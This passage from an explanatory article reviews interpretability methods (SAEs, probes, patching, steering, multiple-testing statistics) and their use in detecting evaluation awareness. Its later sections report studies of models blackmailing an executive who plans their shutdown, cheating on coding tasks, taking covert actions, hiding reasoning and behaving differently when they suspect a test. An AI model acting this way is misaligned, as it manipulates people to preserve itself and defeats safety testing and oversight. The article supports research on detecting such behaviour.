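where x is an activation of n numbers, each fⱼ is the direction of one feature, and aⱼ is that feature's strength. There are many more features than n, but most strengths are zero for any one token.

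Three features can be represented with two numbers if their directions are 120 degrees apart: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The first number is −0.5 when either f₂ or f₃ is active, so recording only that number doesn't show which one is active. When a single feature is active, taking the dot product of the whole vector with each direction identifies it. For example, when only f₁ is active, the three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the highest score is the one for f₁.

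The method is less accurate when several features are active at once. If f₁ and f₂ are both active, each scores only 0.5. If all three are active, the vector is (0, 0), the same as when none are. A network can still work this way if its features are rarely active. When each feature is active on 1 percent of tokens, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on one token in 10,000.

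*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that learned to represent features in superposition. Like real image models, they had both polysemantic neurons and cleanly interpretable ones. The researchers expected superposition to occur in large models too, but were much less sure that the exact geometry would be the same.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the separate features it is supposed to find. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE on them. When every direction was active equally often, three types captured about 67 percent of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the true directions. One of the three closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active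 for each input, found 99.9 percent of them.

When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43 percent of the features and the other three types found 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the features found were among the most common. Real activations may not be built from random directions like these, so the percentages may not apply to them. The bias towards common features is still a problem for anyone looking for rare behaviour, because the dictionary may have no entry for it.

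### Large values that hardly change

In many language models, a few values, known as massive activations, are far larger than all the others and barely depend on the input. Sorting a log by size to find the important events therefore puts nearly the same entries at the top for every prompt.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) tested what these values do in two Llama 2 models by setting them to zero in one test and to their average in another. The models needed the values, but the small variations from one input to the next didn't matter. The paper concluded that the values act as fixed biases, or constants that the model adds to its calculations.

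*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains that massive activations appear on specific types of token and in very few dimensions, which stay the same from input to input. They emerge within a single layer in Llama 2 but build up over many layers in some other models, such as Phi-2 and OPT. Later layers then concentrate their attention on these tokens, which connects massive activations to the attention sinks described earlier.

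Massive activations can also distort comparisons between vectors. If two unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers, each with a typical size of 1, are both given a value of 1,000 in the same position, their cosine similarity rises from about 0 to 0.996. A search for similar activations would then mostly find tokens that share that large value. It helps to compare each value with its own average and spread, calculated separately for the tokens that carry massive activations.

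### Components that duplicate one another

If a researcher removes a component and the output stays the same, the component may still be part of the computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the field, gives a minimal example. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing either node alone changes nothing, but removing both breaks the system. An explanation that mentions only A fits the ordinary behaviour as well as one that mentions only B. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the output depends on A.

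Language models have similar redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time and found that another layer partly made up for the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so makes backups useful.

An apparent backup can also have a simpler cause. Models rescale the residual stream before using it, so removing one component's contribution can make the others relatively larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, that supported the correct answer, yet setting the head's output to zero could increase that answer's lead. Rescaling was the only possible cause, given the model's design and the head's position in the last attention layer.

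*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that part of the apparent repair also comes from components that already counteracted the removed one in the intact model. The size of the change after removing a component is therefore a poor measure of how much it normally contributes.

### Information the model doesn't use

A probe can predict a property from an activation even if the rest of the network doesn't use that property. A vector for the word "Marseille" probably contains information about France, whether or not the model uses it to finish the sentence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Ravichander and colleagues (2021), who showed that probes can detect properties that are present only because they come from the model's word embeddings.

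In the position paper's test of this, researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Probes on the embeddings alone, before any layer had run, reached an R² of about 0.45 (1 means perfect prediction). With the same embeddings but random weights in every layer, the R² at the last layer was still about 0.38. The trained model did clearly better in its final layers, so training had added something. But a researcher who reported only the trained model's score would credit its layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

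### Records that follow from other records

The tokens determine the activations, and the activations determine the SAE features and probe scores, so recording them all adds little new information. For example, if a lie-detection probe and an SAE feature labelled "deception" both use the same layer-40 vector, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources, because the same cause could make both wrong.

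Derived values can still be useful, because a few named features are easier to read than 7,168 numbers. A property that follows from the text in principle may also be much easier to detect after the model has computed it. A researcher can check this by training a classifier on the text alone. If it predicts the outcome equally well, the internal signal adds nothing to the transcript.

### A million comparisons

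Say a researcher has an SAE with a million features and wants to know which ones differ between harmful and harmless prompts. For each feature, the researcher calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference if the feature doesn't really differ. At a threshold of 0.01, about 1 percent of the features, or 10,000, will pass even if none really differ. Many of these false hits will probably seem meaningful to someone looking for signs of harm.

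The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of any false hit by the number of tests. For a 5 percent chance and a million tests, the threshold for each test is 0.05 / 1,000,000, or 5 in 100 million. This keeps false hits rare, but it misses many real differences that are small or appear in only a few prompts.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It accepts some false hits but limits their expected share of the results:

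FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of features reported and V is the number of those that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most αr/m, where α is the chosen rate, and reports the first r features.

With a million features and α = 0.05, the threshold for r = 1,000 is 0.00005. If 1,000 features have p-values below that, the procedure reports them all. Chance alone would produce about 50 p-values that small, which is 5 percent of the 1,000. When no feature differs, every reported feature is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of reporting any feature, as *On Asymptotic Behaviors of Stepwise Multiple Testing Procedures* (2022) points out.

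These calculations are less reliable when features tend to be active together, which is common in SAEs. Correlation makes the number of false hits at a threshold of 0.01 much harder to predict, although the expected number stays the same. With a million independent features, there will nearly always be between 9,700 and 10,300 false hits. If the features instead form 1,000 groups of 1,000 identical copies, false hits occur in batches of 1,000, and totals of 5,000 or 15,000 would not be unusual. If all the features are copies of one another, there are no false hits 99 percent of the time and a million the other 1 percent.

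The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests are correlated, but correlation makes it stricter than necessary. In the example with 1,000 groups, there are only 1,000 different tests, so a threshold of 0.00005 would be enough.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is proven to control the false discovery rate (FDR) for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. For arbitrary correlation, according to Shang and Guo (2026) in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure*, the guarantee worsens by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests and is about 14 for a million tests. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) proves that the FDR can exceed its target even for correlated two-sided Gaussian tests, which look for both increases and decreases in normally distributed data.

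Shang and Guo show that the excess stays within a fixed factor if the correlation between two tests falls quickly enough as they get farther apart in the list. This is hard to apply to an SAE, because its features have no natural order. Dividing α by the factor of 14 restores the guarantee, but *Differentially Private False Discovery Rate Control* (2018) notes that this correction can be stricter than Bonferroni. With a million tests, the corrected threshold is stricter than Bonferroni's unless at least 15 features pass.

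Even when the average proportion of false discoveries is correct, the proportion in a single analysis may be far from it. Kluger and Owen (2021), in *A central limit theorem for the Benjamini-Hochberg false discovery proportion*, describe "bursty" behaviour, in which the procedure usually reports no false discoveries but occasionally reports a great many. Their simulations suggest that this is severe when many tests are strongly correlated across the whole list.

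To allow for the correlations between features, a researcher can shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the prompts and repeat the whole analysis, perhaps 100 times. Shuffling preserves these correlations but breaks any link between the features and harm. If the real labels give 12,000 hits and several of the shuffles give more, the result is unremarkable. The researcher should shuffle labels across whole prompts, not individual tokens, because the tokens in a prompt are not independent.

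*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses artificial copies of the features, called knockoffs, instead of shuffled labels. The knockoffs have the same correlations as the real features but add no information about the outcome beyond what the real features provide. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the outcome sufficiently better than its knockoff. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M on film reviews and selected 129 as related to sentiment, with a target false discovery rate of 10 percent.

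Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75 percent are noise or spurious correlations. A feature can fail a strict test and still be related to sentiment, particularly if it overlaps with another feature that passed. The guarantee also assumes that the features are normally distributed, which is a poor description of SAE features because they are zero most of the time.

None of these methods can correct a biased comparison. If the harmful prompts are longer than the harmless ones, thousands of features may differ between the two sets because of length, and collecting more data will only make those differences more statistically significant.

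### A complete record of a microprocessor

A fuller record would not necessarily solve these problems. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested a version of this claim on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical form, the Atari games console. They studied the chip with methods neuroscientists use on brains, and could check their findings because engineers understand the chip completely. They simulated its 3,510 transistors as it started up three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation produced about 1.5 GB of data a second, including the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

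The first experiment disabled transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two. Those 385 perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needed and another didn't, so it would be naive to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

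Recording activity gave similar results. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of those examined was directly involved in setting it. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but finding them explains little about how the chip runs a program.

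The study is strong evidence that complete, noise-free data isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about any particular method for language models, because a hand-designed chip differs from a trained network and Jonas and Kording didn't test tools such as SAEs. They acknowledge that starting three games exercises only part of what the chip does. Disabling transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They suggest that someone who already understood binary arithmetic might have been able to look for an adder and find one.

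### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good scores for SAE features show that a model has learned something, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They randomised all the weights in one version and kept the trained embeddings in another. As a control, they gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

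For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features. It was then given passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers, while those for the noise control were close to chance. In smaller models, the random networks scored somewhat lower.

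In the random networks, each feature tended to respond to only one token or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe, so a feature can score highly because it is simple, even if the model computes nothing interesting with it.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. Some of their SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B had feature directions fixed at random values. Others had directions that could move only a limited distance from a random start, and others had random activation patterns. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts with single features (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

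The "random" version that matched the fully trained SAEs on interpretability was only partly random, because its directions could move a little during training. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. That leaves a good deal of room for learning, especially with at least 73,728 features to choose from.

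### The dead salmon

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for multiple tests found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to respond to the photographs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* explains that a scan can involve more than 100,000 tests, one for each small volume of the brain, so even a threshold of 0.001 can produce about 100 false positives. *Go Figure*, an article on images in neuroscience, reports that no active regions remained after correction and that people often misquote the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable.

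The position paper repeats the experiment with BERT after replacing its weights with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through this randomized model and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Without correction, several correlations were significant at the 0.05 level. A probe also predicted each review's sentiment better than chance.

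Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations but not the probe's success, because a random network passes on a good deal of information about the words in a review. The researchers therefore propose comparing a trained model with many random ones. If B is the number of random networks and c is how many of them score at least as well as the trained model, then

p = (1 + c) / (B + 1).

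With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5 percent threshold.

This test was applied to BERT with 100 random versions and 1,000 reviews. Every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers and a larger test might confirm it.

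### What random baselines can refute

The random-network results can be misread in the same way as the salmon study. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs find nothing in trained models. Their result shows that high average scores don't prove a model has learned complex features, but a claim about a particular feature can still be supported by other evidence, such as a causal test.

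Random layers can also preserve much of the sparse structure of text, which comes from most words and topics being absent from any given passage. An SAE may therefore describe the text accurately without revealing anything about what the model learned. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, an online discussion of the result, relays a further reply from interpretability researchers that the finding is valid, but that the automatic labelling method explains part of it.

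Random baselines do much worse when the property isn't already visible in the input. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study of chess-trained models by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. In chess, a threat to two pieces at once depends on where all the pieces stand, so no single move in the text reveals it.

Other measures also separate trained language models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high description scores for a random GPT-2, but the features didn't reappear when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for meaning in groups of raw dimensions without an SAE, searched for 175 features in random versions of three models and found none in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B and 11 in Mistral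 7B.

### Looking before having a hypothesis

Examining a log without a hypothesis is still useful, because people can't form hypotheses about structure they have never seen. For example, researchers noticed massive activations, which are visible in a simple plot of sizes, before running the tests that identified them as biases. Despite their criticisms, Korznikov and colleagues credit early SAE work by Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Huben and colleagues (2024) with discovering features for DNA sequences and legal language, which an SAE can find without labels for those topics.

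*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements, but only until a researcher presents a pattern as a finding. The prompts that suggested the pattern can't also confirm it, because the researcher picked it from thousands for how well it fit those prompts. Researchers can avoid this problem with little extra work by setting aside half the prompts before looking at any results, then testing the pattern on them.

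### Controls for a claim from a log

Stronger claims need more controls. The comparison with a random network and the causal test are unnecessary for showing only that a signal predicts an outcome, but both matter for showing that the model learned to compute the property and uses it.

| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Compare output with and without hooks, and check token alignment | Errors in the record |
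| Count every feature, layer, position and threshold tried, and correct for the total | Chance hits |
| Shuffle the labels across prompts and repeat the whole analysis | Chance hits among correlated features |
| Test the result on prompts that played no part in finding it | Patterns specific to one set of prompts |
| Match the two sets of prompts for length, topic and format | Real differences that have nothing to do with the claim |
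| Try to predict the same outcome from the text alone | Signals that add nothing to the transcript |
| Repeat the analysis on the same network with random layers and trained embeddings | Structure already present in the text or embeddings |
| Compare the signal with others of similar size and frequency | Results that almost any signal would give |
| Retrain the SAE or probe from another random start | Features that depend on one training run |
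| Change the value and check the behaviour, then make an equally large change elsewhere | Information the model doesn't use, and general disruption |

Most of these take little computation compared with collecting the log. Shuffling labels requires no new activations, and randomising a network's layers requires no training, though the researcher has to rerun the prompts. Retraining a large SAE is the main exception. Each one in the Korznikov study took about 12 hours on a single GPU.

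## Choosing signals by starting from a hypothesis

A researcher who starts from a specific hypothesis can ignore almost everything a model computes. The hypothesis determines which prompts to run, which vectors to save and which results would count against it. For example, the hypothesis might be that a model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it represents whether it is being tested. Evaluation awareness matters because a model that behaves well only in tests would pass safety checks that it should fail.

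### Stating the claim and what would refute it

The hypothesis "the model knows it is being tested" is too vague to check, but researchers can test two more specific claims. The first is that, at some layer, one direction in the residual stream separates tests from real requests, whatever their format. The second is that moving activations along this direction changes the model's behaviour in safety tests.

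Before looking at any results, the researcher should write down what would refute each part. The first part fails if the direction can't separate new tests from new requests in the same format. The second fails if moving activations equally far along unrelated directions changes the behaviour just as much.

The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real request. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. A researcher might decide in advance that an AUROC below 0.8 on an unfamiliar format counts as a failure.

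### Building contrasting prompts

The easy way to collect data is to take tests from public benchmarks and real requests from chat logs. A probe trained on these could score 0.99 by detecting multiple-choice options. It could also use length or topic, since benchmark questions tend to be shorter and more academic than real conversations.

It is better to vary the format and the purpose separately:

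| | Test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A benchmark question | A student's homework question |
| Conversation | A staged request that tempts the model to misbehave | An ordinary request for help |

With 100 prompts in each cell, matched for length and topic, format no longer predicts the answer. Format may matter most in small models, since *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that evaluation awareness depends less on format and more on context as models get larger.

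An even tighter contrast changes only one line of a prompt. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a coding task saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result is tentative and comes from one environment. A direction built from such pairs might represent only the word "benchmark", so the set also needs prompts that suggest a test without naming it.

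Pooling data from different environments can create a misleading correlation even when the measurements are sound. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 took fewer covert actions in runs where it wrote that it might be in a test. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* attributes this correlation to differences between environments and reports no consistent correlation within single environments. Apollo withdrew its earlier view that the correlation was clear evidence that recognising tests made GPT-5 behave honestly.

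How many conversations a probe needs for training depends on the concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT with 10 to 590 synthetic conversations. Probes for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their best AUROC with 80 conversations. Probes for whether a reply followed the user's instruction needed 350 or more.

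Most of the gap came from differences in how well a probe trained on one kind of example worked on other kinds. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds, but the score for instruction-following was 0.80. Within a single kind, about 7 to 11 samples were enough to get half the possible improvement for all three concepts.

A signal for evaluation awareness may or may not transfer from one kind of test to another. A researcher can find out by training on one kind and scoring the others. If transfer is poor, 40 prompts from each of ten kinds will be more useful than 400 from one.

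### Choosing layers and positions

The last token of the prompt is a good place to start recording. By then the model has processed the whole request but hasn't begun its reply. In most chat models this token is the same formatting marker every time, so differences between prompts in the activations there can't come from the token itself. Storing its hidden states from all 61 layers of DeepSeek-V3 takes only 350 MB for 400 prompts.

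*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* instead scores every token and averages the scores. This method detects clues anywhere in the prompt, but averaging dilutes brief ones, as pooling does.

A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best one will overstate the result, as with any multiple comparison. The researcher should choose the layer using one set of prompts and report its score on another.

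It also matters whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5. The same paper plots the AUROC's distance from 0.5, which shows where a signal is strongest but treats 0.2 like 0.8. An AUROC of 0.2 on new data means the direction usually ranks real requests above tests. The activations still contain information about the difference, but the reader has failed to generalise.

### Fitting the simplest reader

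A difference-of-means direction requires no training. The researcher averages the activations for each class and subtracts:

v = mean(a | test) − mean(a | real)

The score for a new activation a is a · v/‖v‖.

A linear probe learns its direction w and an offset b from the labelled examples:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · a + b)))

Here p is the estimated probability that the prompt is a test. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as likely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because a probe with 7,168 weights can nearly always separate 400 training prompts perfectly, even if the labels are random.

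The difference of means and a probe can give different directions. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first contains the test signal plus some noise, and the second contains the same noise alone. The difference of means is (1, 0), but a probe detects tests more accurately with (1, −1), because subtracting the second number cancels the noise. The probe's direction is worse for changing the model's behavior, because moving along it also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with testing.

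One weakness of a difference of means is that it contains everything that differs on average between the two sets. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) tries to split such mixtures into more consistent directions, using an SAE with only 16 features. Matching the prompts more closely reduces the mixing before the difference is computed, and is easier to check.

A control task shows how much a probe can achieve by memorising. In Hewitt and Liang's 2019 version, each word gets an arbitrary label, which the probe must predict from the activation. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is the probe's selectivity. For test awareness, a researcher can give each prompt template an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe. If that probe scores 0.90 on new prompts from those templates, a score of 0.95 on the real task is unimpressive.

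The final score should come from kinds of test that were not used to build the direction. If the direction still performs well on them and beats a classifier that reads only the text, the next step is to find out whether the model uses the information.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies a value from one run into another. The researcher runs the test version and the real version of a prompt, then repeats the real version with one activation taken from the test run. If m measures the behaviour, the share of the difference that the copied value restores is

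R = (m_patched − m_real) / (m_test − m_real).

For example, suppose the model has a 90 percent chance of refusing a request in the test version and a 40 percent chance in the real one. If patching layer 30 raises the chance from 40 to 80 percent, R is 0.8.

A high R doesn't show that the copied value represents testing. Copying the whole residual stream at the last layer and last token always gives R = 1 for the next token, because it copies the answer itself. Patching it earlier also copies every other difference between the prompts. Patching only the component along v is more specific. The two prompts must also line up, because an extra line in one puts different words at the same position.

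### Ablation

Ablation removes something and checks what changes. To remove a direction, the researcher subtracts the activation's component along it, where v̂ is v scaled to length 1:

a′ = a − (a · v̂)v̂

Zero isn't always a neutral value. If this component lies between 4 and 6 on every ordinary prompt, setting it to zero produces a state that never occurs on those prompts, and any change in behaviour may come from that unusual state. Setting the component to its average on real requests avoids this. If behaviour doesn't change, the component may still matter, because another component may compensate for its absence.

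The Insider's *ИИ-модель Claude вела себя этично на проверках безопасности, потому что распознавала слежку*, a Russian news report, describes an ablation experiment on test awareness from a study that Anthropic published on 6 July 2026. In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down is hiding an affair. Representations of "fake" and "invented" were active before the model began its reply. The model never blackmailed the executive in normal runs, but did in some runs after the researchers disabled those representations.

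### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

a′ = a + αcv̂

The constant c sets a typical scale for the layer, and α is the steering strength. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of intervention to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A judge model rates their output from 0 (no mention of a test) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test).

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a test in which researchers knew the correct answer in advance. They trained a model to use Python type hints, which label the kinds of data in a program, during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector then made the model behave during evaluation as it would in deployment. This shows the method can work, though test awareness that arises in ordinary training may be harder to suppress.

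Steering in the wrong direction can be hard to spot. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two directions for steering deception, one from a difference of means and one from a trained linear probe. At a strength of +2, the difference-of-means direction had an effect of +1.53 on the study's normalised scale, while the probe's direction had an effect of only +0.13. At −2, which should have reduced deception, the probe's direction had an effect of +0.37, the kind of failure the two-number example predicts.

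Strong steering also damages the output. On role-playing prompts in the same study, steering away from deception with the difference of means at −2 raised the judge's deception score from 6.71 to 7.96. But coherence fell from 6.25 to 2.96, so the text may have been too garbled for the judge to score reliably.

The effect of steering can also reverse as its strength changes. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that steering against altruism made a model slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2. Beyond that, the model offered more money in two of the games. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that in the blackmail test, moderate steering towards "angry" made an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmail more often. At high strength, the model instead told the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage.

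A direction's name also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Steering towards "calm" reduced blackmail in that version of Sonnet 4.5. But akulakov reports in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* that steering Claude Mythos Preview towards peaceful and relaxed emotions shortened its deliberation and increased destructive actions.

Small samples make these effects harder to detect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) used 20 stories for each steering strength and type of lie. When a model lied on its résumé in 70 percent of unsteered stories, the 90 percent confidence interval ran from 52 to 84 percent. An experiment needs about 290 runs per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 30 percent at the usual 5 percent significance threshold.

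Even a reliable steering effect shows only that the model responds to an added vector, and the model may never use that direction on its own. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of experiments that added a concept's vector and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Other factors could account for much of the apparent success at this in open models. A good steering test therefore includes several unrelated vectors of the same size, a range of strengths, and a check that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

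### Using gradients to decide what to test

Patching every layer and token separately is expensive. A 200-token prompt in a 61-layer model has 12,200 places to patch, and each needs its own run. Gradient attribution estimates all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated change in m = (a_test − a_real) · ∇m

The gradient ∇m gives the effect on m of a very small change in the activation during the real run. The formula assumes that this effect is proportional to the size of the change.

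That assumption can fail badly. Suppose one component contributes 8 to a score that would otherwise be zero, and a sigmoid turns the score into a probability of 0.9997. The sigmoid is so flat there that the gradient-based estimate of the drop in probability from removing the component is 0.003, while the real drop is 0.5. Measuring the score before the sigmoid solves the problem here, and averaging the gradient at several points between the two runs helps more generally.

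The ranking is therefore best used to choose where to run the more compute-intensive test. A researcher might patch the top 50 places, plus 50 random ones from lower down to see how much the ranking missed. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic used gradient attribution to pick out causally important SAE features in Mythos Preview.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph applies the same idea to the connections between features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first replace the model's feed-forward parts with a transcoder, a dictionary that computes their output from a small number of active features. They then fix the attention weights and the normalisation at their values from the original run. Each feature's input is now a simple sum, and feature s contributes

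contribution of s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ,

where aₛ is the strength of s and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

The full graph is too large to read. To prune it, the researchers turn the contributions into shares, put them in a matrix A and add up the influence along paths of every length (A + A² + A³ + …). They keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour.

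Besides missing those 20 percent, the graph leaves the error nodes unexplained, and because the attention weights are fixed, it can't show why a head attended where it did. In the team's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model with a transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original for about half of a varied set of prompts. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A pruned graph is therefore a set of hypotheses about a single prompt, and each important connection still needs an ablation or steering test in the original model.

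### Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5

Read and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), looked in large open models for evaluation awareness and for evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves differently because it treats the situation as a test. They found awareness in Kimi K2.5 and signs of gaming in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters.

Kimi K2.5 wrote that it might be in a test in about a quarter of its runs of the blackmail scenario. It blackmailed at similar rates with and without such a statement, so the comparison showed no sign of gaming. But the model may have represented the situation as a test in the other runs without writing so, which weakens the comparison. If it did this in every run, splitting the runs by what it wrote would not measure the effect of awareness.

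Steering avoids that problem, and an AISI team used it on GLM-5. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated summary of the work, the team built vectors from contrasts between evaluation and deployment and added them at every layer. It also built control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to that contrast, such as one about placing a book on the top shelf and one about placing it on the bottom shelf.

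The bookshelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. GLM-5 usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards "bottom shelf", but never when steered towards "top shelf", when it often wrote that it was being evaluated. The team had checked mathematics and tool-use scores to make sure that steering hadn't broken the model.

The evaluation vectors may still have worked as intended, but their effect on blackmail can't prove it, because a vector about bookshelves has the same effect. A stronger test would be to build vectors from dozens of unrelated contrasts and check whether the evaluation vector's effect falls outside the range of theirs.

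### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes the experiment that the AISI team copied. The researchers measured misaligned behaviour and how often the model mentioned being tested, with and without steering against test awareness. According to the passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, one of the steering vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced mentions of testing. The steered model misbehaved more often than unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Random controls had much smaller effects.

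This is better evidence than a probe score, and even the AISI team thought Anthropic was probably detecting real gaming. But the controls may have been too weak, because a random direction among thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with anything the model uses. The bookshelf result suggests that a better control is a contrast between two real sentences, which produces a direction that occurs in practice.

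Anthropic also looked for cases where a model recognized a test without saying so. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated test recognition at a rate above 5 percent in 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, while explicit mentions stayed near zero in most. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a fluent description can still be wrong, and the researchers therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

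Rates like these don't measure how much awareness changes behaviour. In the later card for Mythos 5.2, a judge model flagged 43 percent of audit transcripts as containing a choice shaped by test awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card does not estimate the direction or size of the effect. Repeating the audit with the awareness direction suppressed, alongside well-chosen control vectors, would provide an estimate. That estimate would apply only to Mythos 5.2, since *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering test awareness affected safety behaviour differently in different models.

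### Judging the work by practical tasks

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that researchers should judge their methods by measurable progress on useful tasks. Fully reverse-engineering a network had proved slow, and researchers could easily convince themselves that an attractive explanation was true. That mistake is harder to make when a task has a clear score, such as detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. The team also recommended trying simple methods first. Earlier that year, it had cut back its SAE research after SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary linear probes on such a task.

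Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal of understanding networks completely. He argued that a real understanding of mechanisms is more likely to carry over to future models than methods that happen to work on current ones. Another objection is that researchers often develop useful tools without a specific task in mind. They were studying superposition before anyone trained SAEs to audit a model. The DeepMind team did allow exploration, as long as researchers set a time limit and then tested their findings.

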